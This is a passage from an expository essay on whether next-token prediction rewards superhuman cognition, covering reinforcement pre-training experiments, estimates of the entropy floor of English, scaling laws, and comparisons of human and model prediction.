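If written steps help a model answer questions, they might also help it predict ordinary text. Dong and colleagues tested this by letting a model reason before predicting the next token of someone else's writing. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and makes whatever led to them more likely.

The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. The researchers kept only the positions where the next token was hard for a small model to predict. Training started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to reason about problems. At each position, the model generated eight attempts, each consisting of a chain of reasoning and a prediction. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its prediction matched the start of the real continuation and ended at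 a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

They then tested it on solutions it hadn't seen. They grouped the tokens by how uncertain the original model was about them, and left the tokens that model predicted confidently out of even the "easy" group.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, direct prediction | 41.9% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, direct prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
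| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pre-training, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The original model did very badly when it reasoned first, so its direct predictions are the fairest baseline. The new training added 3.5 percentage points to that baseline on easy tokens, 4.1 on medium ones and 3.3 on hard ones. This brought the model level with a 32-billion-parameter version that predicted directly. Some of the gain may come from practice with competition solutions, because the direct predictors had no extra training on the same text.

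The improvement also takes a lot of computation. Each attempt could run to about 8,000 tokens, so a single training position could require more than 65,000 tokens of output. After training, the model still had to generate a chain of reasoning for every token it predicted. The 32-billion-parameter model needed only one pass per token, which took little more than twice the computation of a pass through the smaller model, so it is far more efficient if the only aim is to predict text.

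Most of the hard tokens remained unpredictable, and missing information probably accounts for many of them. In one example, the text reads "we can go over some", and the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods". All three are sensible, and more reasoning can't determine which one the author chose. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) criticises the whole approach for a related reason, calling next-token matching only a "pseudo-reward" because a text often has several valid continuations. Selecting tokens that a small model is uncertain about makes this worse, because the uncertainty may come from a difficult calculation or an arbitrary choice of words.

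A reward for exact matches counts only correct guesses, so, unlike the loss used in ordinary training, it also does not train the model to be calibrated.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that is closer to the loss. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the real next token *x* after writing a thought *c*, and *p*₀ is the probability from a slowly updated copy that doesn't think, the reward in bits is

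$$r = \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid \text{context}, c)}{p_0(x \mid \text{context})}$$

A thought that raises the probability of the next token from 1/8 to 1/2 gets a reward of 2 bits, and one that lowers the probability gets a negative reward. The average reward is how much thinking reduces the loss relative to the copy. If the next token is the roll of a fair eight-sided die and the copy gives each face a probability of 1/8, no thought can get a positive reward on average. The method therefore directs the model towards tokens where extra computation is useful.

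They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-1.7B-Base on thoughts before one randomly chosen token in each document. With equal computation, it scored 42.9% on a set of mathematics and science tests, against 35.7% for a model that used the method of Dong and colleagues. In a separate comparison, it scored 43.4%, against 38.0% for a model given ordinary training with the same computation on about 35 times as many tokens.

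These scores measure how well the models answered questions, not how well they predicted new text. Some of the advantage may also come from learning to write answers in a form that suits the tests. The method raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.8% to 61.3%, but the 18.5-point gap shrank to 2.8 points after both versions received the same further training in reasoning.

Later work changes either the reward or the form of the reasoning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a model reason before writing a longer continuation, and a second model judges whether the result matches the original closely enough in meaning or facts. This avoids penalising a model for choosing different words, but it can't supply facts that the context leaves open. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that reuse their layers several times before predicting a token,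 so they gain sequential steps without writing text. A 2.6-billion-parameter model improved by less than 0.8 percentage points on each of five general tests, including 0.12 points on MMLU-Pro.

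## Which barriers reward a more capable predictor

Training rewards an improvement according to how many bits it saves. Even a text that is extremely hard to predict therefore creates no pressure to improve if no reachable improvement would save bits. The table compares the six kinds of text on this point, using figures from the earlier examples.

| Text | Main barrier | Bits that feasible improvements could save | Does partial progress lower the loss? | Does the skill exceed the author's? |
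|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash before a random 128-bit plaintext | Infeasible computation | Practically none of 256 per line | No | Yes, and everyone else's |
| Abstract before its paper | Missing information | 0.29 of 0.97 on whether a drug worked | Yes, until the probabilities match the real frequencies | It takes wider reading but no deeper reasoning |
| Record in its harder order | Costly computation | Up to 17.8 per line for small primes, unknown for chess | Hardly for primes, yes for chess | The author never needed it, but people can learn it |
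| Text with an unstated fact | Missing information and costly computation | 8 of 11 per row with three hidden cells | Yes, as clues rule out possibilities | Sometimes |
| Papers and news from after the training data | Missing information and costly computation | At least 0.25 of 0.95 on a neuroscience result | Yes | Often |
| Answer without its working | Costly computation | Up to 5.9 after a long list of swaps | Hardly for swaps, yes for gliders | Rarely, since the author had time and tools |

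The hash list has the largest excess in the table but creates the least pressure towards a more capable predictor. As in encrypted rock-paper-scissors, slightly better attacks on the hash barely lower the loss. Gradient descent makes small changes to the current model, so a much lower loss elsewhere has no effect unless the changes that lead towards it also lower the loss.

A text rewards superhuman cognition only if partial progress lowers the predictor's loss and further progress takes a skill that the text's authors lacked. Brahe's journal meets both conditions, because each gain in accuracy about Mars would have lowered the loss and Brahe could not predict the planet's positions himself. Papers and news published after the training data was collected often meet both too. A list of hashes fails the first condition, and a correlation that a biologist calculated by computer fails the second.

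### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues isolated the effect of partial progress in an experiment with three cellular automata. The models had to predict a row of cells 48 steps ahead, and exact simulation took the same amount of computation under each rule.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then settles | Low | Low |
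| 30 | No progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and if the ends of the row join, the last row is the first row shifted by 48 places. Once a model has learned where to copy from, it has nothing left to gain. Under Rule 54, recognising one more kind of glider or collision improves the prediction a little, so the pressure to improve lasts much longer.

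Rule 30 shows that pressure depends on the learner as well as the text. Similar models learned to run the rule for eight steps, but at 48 steps no small change during training lowered the loss. With a different network, or training that began with fewer steps, small changes might lower the loss on the same text. The entries in the table of six texts could likewise change as methods improve.

What models learn when prediction is difficult can also help them with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on automata of the same class as Rule 54 did better on later tasks than models trained on other classes.

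### How much loss remains in ordinary text

In 1951, Claude Shannon used guessing experiments to estimate the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Large models now have losses below that range on some collections of text. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, cite 0.54 bits per byte for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for DeepSeek-V3, on excerpts from the Pile, a mixed collection. A character of ordinary English takes one byte, but the Pile is a different kind of text from Shannon's, so these losses are only roughly comparable with his estimate.

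The more recent *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured a loss of 0.48 bits per byte on a collection of recent text for the best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. A curve fitted to the losses of 28 combinations of models and settings levelled off at 0.46. The difference is 0.024 bits per byte, or about 5% of the model's loss.

If that floor is right, this small difference still leaves room for many mistakes, because it amounts to one bit every 42 characters, or about every seven words. A model that had no idea whether the councilmen or the demonstrators feared violence lost one bit on the whole sentence.

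But the floor depends heavily on the formula fitted. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) interprets its fitted floor as the conditional entropy of the data, but notes that such limits are sensitive to the sample and the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the losses of models trained on code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while a newer one called Farseer gave a floor near zero. If a formula like Farseer also held for the recent text, almost all of the 0.48 bits would be excess.

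*Scaling Laws for Code* defends the lower floor by arguing that a long enough passage occurs only once in a finite collection, so only one continuation follows it and the conditional entropy of that continuation within the collection is zero. This argument holds only for a predictor that never has to predict text outside the collection. A long transcript of die rolls is almost certainly unique, but the next roll still has 3 bits of entropy.

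More context reduces the loss on new text. Shannon's results suggested that the entropy per character stops falling after about 100 characters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the losses of four models with up to 8 billion parameters. On web pages and Wikipedia, the losses kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. On poems, the loss was higher and seemed to level off. About half of the decline in the models' uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that they could predict almost with certainty. Some of the information that seems to be missing when a paragraph is read alone is therefore available several pages earlier.

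Badger and Neligeorge looked for a way to approach the entropy with less compute than training ever larger language models. One network reads a whole passage and compresses it into a short code. A second network uses the code to predict the passage from left to right. On average, the length of the code plus the second network's remaining loss can't be less than the entropy. After about 33 billion training tokens, this total was about 3.8 bits per token for full-length passages, compared with 3.7 for a similar ordinary model. They expected their method to overtake the ordinary model at about 46 billion tokens. They give no figure for the entropy of English as a whole, and their estimates for individual tokens are inaccurate for roughly the first hundred tokens of a passage.

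The amount of structure left to learn is a separate quantity from the loss. Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the information in web text, though a larger one than in chess games or images. For data that follow a formula like Chinchilla's, they derive the epiplexity of a dataset of *D* tokens when computation is unlimited:

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, B\, D^{\,1-\beta}$$

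*B* and β come from *B*/*D*^β, the part of the formula that shrinks as the amount of data *D* grows. With Chinchilla's values of 410.7 and 0.28, a trillion tokens would contain about 10¹¹ bits of learnable structure, or 13 gigabytes. The remaining loss would be more than 2.5 × 10¹² bits, so structure would make up less than 4% of the total. This way of measuring epiplexity usually gives figures several times higher than the more rigorous one, so the true share may be even smaller.

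### Why a fitted floor cannot identify the barrier

Suppose two training collections are identical except that one includes a million die rolls where the other has a million digits from a pseudorandom generator. The entropy of the first is higher by almost 3 million bits. Researchers train models of many sizes on each collection and fit a curve to the losses to estimate the floor they approach. If the two floors differed noticeably, the training and fitting together would distinguish the generator's output from real randomness, which no feasible test can do. So no method of fitting curves to the losses of trained models can separate missing information from infeasible computation.

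Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's loss with the uncertainty in its predictions. At long contexts, the two nearly matched for three of the four models. This would happen if the models had learned the true probabilities of English, but the researchers note that it could also happen for other reasons. For example, a model that gives each possible value of a pseudorandom digit a probability of 1/8 has an uncertainty and a loss of 3 bits, even though the entropy is zero.

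*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor differently, into a "resolvable" part that additional context would remove and a "subjective" part that neither context nor larger models would. This helps a company decide whether to give a model more documents, but it doesn't separate the two barriers either, because additional context can remove both. A laboratory notebook would supply missing information about an experiment, and a key would make it possible to read an encrypted message that already contains all the information.

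The method of Badger and Neligeorge can in principle expose one kind of infeasible computation. When a hash comes before its plaintext, the first network can see both and put the plaintext in the code. The second network can then compute the hash from it. The total would be 128 bits, the entropy of the line, whereas a feasible left-to-right predictor loses 384 bits. In practice, the networks would probably fail to learn the hash function. The method would fail even in principle on a pseudorandom stream whose seed never appears in the text.

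Ordinary prose probably contains little of this. A 256-bit hash is usually printed as 64 characters, and a text would need about one hash per 10,000 characters to add 0.025 bits per character to the loss. Configuration files may reach that density, but novels and news reports don't. Most of the floor in prose more likely comes from missing information, such as which of several good words the writer happened to choose. Some may come from processes that nobody could feasibly simulate, including those in the writer's brain.

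### People against models

Language models passed people at predicting text years ago, so whether training rewards them beyond the human level is no longer a hypothetical question. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read web pages one token at a time and guessed what came next, 18,530 times in all. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, did no better than the rest.

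Part of the gap came from the way models divide text into tokens, which is unfamiliar to people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. That restriction also excluded many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Counting correct guesses ignores the rest of the predictor's probabilities, so the researchers ran a second experiment to estimate people's loss. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 participants instead saw the real next token beside one produced by a small version of GPT-2 and stated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used the ratio of these two likelihoods to estimate the probability that people gave to the real token. People had a higher loss than the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Poor calibration probably accounts for some of the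 difference, because people could choose from only 11 levels of confidence and some found the scoring confusing.

An older comparison, from a 2020 presentation, favoured people, with a loss of about 3.6 bits per word against about 4.4 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to an experiment in which people rated how natural sentences sounded. The experimenters had fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extrapolated far beyond them to estimate how well a person would predict text.

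People wrote much more coherent text than GPT-2 but predicted text less well. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, including many that make no difference to whether the text sounds sensible. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text and writing it are different tasks. It also shows that a model can surpass people at prediction while understanding less than they do.

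*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how psychologists use the probabilities from language models to explain how long readers spend on each word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Since then the relationship has reversed, because the models predict many words better than readers do.

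Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. A model is more likely than many readers to predict that "Tupelo" comes after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. Models also keep an exact record of the text so far, so unlike people, they can predict a repeated passage almost perfectly. The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. For example, models predict proper names much better than readers do, and the difference grows with model size.

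Most of this advantage therefore comes from information that people lack or have forgotten. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the same objection to the results of Shlegeris and colleagues, and adds that a model could predict text very well and still plan badly. A fairer test of reasoning would let people search the web and reread the passage before each guess, which would make any remaining lead for the models harder to explain by memory.

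### Does the reward stop at the human level?

Yudkowsky asked whether the difficulty of predicting the internet stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. For prediction itself, experiments show that it does not. Models with 125 million parameters predicted text better than people, and larger models have continued to reduce their loss. Nothing in the training changed when models passed the human level. The measurements don't show how much of the later progress came from better reasoning and how much came from knowing more facts, such as people's birthplaces.

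Kulveit thought that comparing how hard it is to predict text with how hard it is to be human explains little. In his view, human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet. A physicist who analyses collisions in a particle accelerator, for example, has to predict the output of a very complicated process. People don't become perfect predictors of everything they could observe, and Kulveit's point about limited resources applies to them as much as to language models.

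The order in which models learn supports Kulveit's view. In a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, gradient descent first reduced the loss from frequent, easy patterns. The model's predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final accuracy, while its use of distant text improved much more slowly.

But a predictor may be poor at judging where more effort would help, because it is hard to know in advance which tokens need it. Badger and Neligeorge trained a network to reproduce their estimates of how predictable each token was. The network accounted for 92% of the variation in those estimates when it could see the token, but only 37% when it could not. A model might therefore use capacity on random digits for some time, or neglect a calculation that it could have learned.

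Kulveit's argument is decisive for hashes and lottery numbers, where a model can't make even the first improvement. It has less force against Yudkowsky's claim about texts like Brahe's journal. Once a model has learned the grammar and the common facts, the remaining improvements are harder, and a larger model has the capacity to make more of them. How many it makes depends on how many bits each one saves.

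### Are the last bits the deepest?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that the last small gains in prediction depend on abilities that matter a great deal to a reader. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to between 3 and 4. By about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, even important abilities save very little. Getting "she" right in a sentence about Janelle and ice cream saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering over ten sentences that somebody has died saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen estimated that people need about 0.7 bits per character. Models at the time needed over 0.4 bits more, and Branwen attributed this gap to causality, common sense and the understanding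 of other minds.

The models that Badger and Neligeorge cite have since reached 0.54 and 0.55 bits per byte, though on different text from the human estimate. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, is the model that found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". This doesn't quite contradict Branwen, whose condition was that a model should predict every string as well as a person could. A model can save enough bits on names and repeated phrases to achieve a better average than a person while still doing worse on a sentence that takes reasoning.

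The last bits may also just be rare. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that models acquire separate pieces of knowledge and skill in order of how often they are useful. Suppose each one saves the same number of bits when it applies, and the *k*-th most useful applies with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α). After a model has learned the first *n*, the excess loss is proportional to

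$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+\alpha}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}$$

This is the smooth decline that researchers observe as models grow. If α is 0.34, the exponent for model size in the Chinchilla formula, doubling the number of skills removes about 21% of the remaining excess. The calculation does not depend on how deep a skill is. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) likewise attributes the decline to the increasingly rare features of natural data, not to anything special about neural networks.

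On this view, a model is under the same pressure to learn an obscure birthplace as an insight into physics if both save the same number of bits equally often. One of Branwen's listed reasons for doubt was that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered this, because it had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Memorising also takes a lot of room when the cases vary. A network can store thousands of sums, but a procedure for addition takes less room than all the sums on the internet.

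The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more pessimistic possibility in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The abilities people care about might depend on a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to detect it. Researchers then couldn't use predictable progress in the loss to estimate when those abilities will arrive.

A model can learn a skill even when the skill lowers its average loss too little to measure. Suppose a skill saves 3 bits on one token in a billion. It lowers the average loss by 0.000000003 bits per token, which no ordinary test would detect. But a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains 15,000 places where the skill applies, and the model gets a clear reward for using it at each one. That might be plenty of examples for learning an unusual idiom, but far too few for learning to predict the results of experiments in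 a new field.

Depth and rarity may be partly correlated. A model learns the frequent, shallow patterns early, so more of the remaining improvement could come from inference. Researchers could test this by taking the tokens that a larger model predicts better than a smaller one and sorting them by whether a person with a search engine could predict them. The share that the person could not predict would show how much of the late progress comes from inference that people find difficult.

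### In order to predict people, or via their reasoning

Christiano also asked how models well short of a perfect loss think. Such a model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what people write. Or it might think usefully by predicting what people write, because the written reasoning steps it reproduces lead it to correct conclusions, just as they do for people.

Christiano proposed testing whether a model forecasts a news story better by predicting the outcome directly or by predicting what a person would write while thinking through the story step by step. If the second way gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying people's reasoning steps. He expected each way to be better in some respects, because models also learn a lot about news stories that people have never put into words.

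Published results suggest that the barriers that reward a more capable predictor vary by subject. On BrainBench, models beat the experts with no written reasoning to copy. In the multiple-choice tests of the last section, writing out steps helped far more in mathematics than in history. This is only weak evidence that the steps came from people, because the model in those tests had learned to reason from another model's output.

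Looking inside a network gives more direct evidence. In his essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander describes research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks in text. The network represents the number of characters so far in the current line, and the length at which lines end, as positions on spirals in a six-dimensional space. It compares them by rotating one against the other. No writer has described that method, so Claude can't have copied it from its training text. Training rewarded correct predictions of line breaks, and gradient descent produced a method for making them.

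Alexander uses the example to argue that a training goal doesn't determine what goes on inside the trained system. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is thinking about arithmetic. The example shows that models can acquire methods nobody wrote down. But counting characters is well short of superhuman cognition, since people can do it too.

A model that reproduces human steps could surpass people by working longer than any person, or by combining steps from fields that no one person has mastered. A model that thinks in order to predict could surpass them by finding a step that no person has taken. Christiano expected the second route to dominate in the limit, with copied steps useful only for getting more computation. He also expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so which route dominates in the models that matter would remain an open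 empirical question.

### The sceptics and the results of 2026

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no reason to think that existing kinds of network could predict text that well, given realistic limits on their size and training data. Another defended the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that a model predicts well when people wrote all the preceding text, but that when it continues from its own text, each mistake becomes part of the context. In a long chess commentary, for example, it may write that a player has captured a queen that is still on the board, and then continue as if this were true.

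*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* distinguishes failures that happen because a model's errors accumulate as it writes from failures that happen because training on other people's finished text never taught it to plan. The failures it reports are of the second kind, and it attributes them to the training method, not to transformers. It also cites work showing that some multi-step tasks become learnable by next-token prediction when the training text includes every step.

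The disproof of Erdős's conjecture and OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science have refuted part of this scepticism. Accumulating errors do not prevent the latest models from writing long, correct proofs, and neither the size of the networks nor the supply of human text kept them from reaching the level of the people who wrote that text.

These results do not show that predicting text produced the ability, because developers train such models on text first and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching a correct answer whether or not anyone has written it. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman ability without any human data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone and became better than any person.

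The models also reason at length before they answer, which they can't do when they predict someone else's text in ordinary training. A model could discover a proof by trying, checking and correcting its work, and still be unable to predict the same proof token by token. Training on text presumably supplied much of the mathematics and many of the steps, but nobody can tell from the finished system how much it supplied.

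To find out, researchers could apply the same reinforcement learning to several models that differ only in how well they predicted text beforehand. If the better predictors then proved more theorems, and the difference did not shrink with further training, that would suggest that prediction contributes more to the ability to prove theorems. Researchers could also test a model before any reinforcement learning, by comparing the probabilities it gives to conjectures that mathematicians later settled with the odds that mathematicians gave at the time. The closest existing result is from BrainBench, where the small model matched the experts without reinforcement learning or written reasoning, though probably by recognising patterns in the literature.
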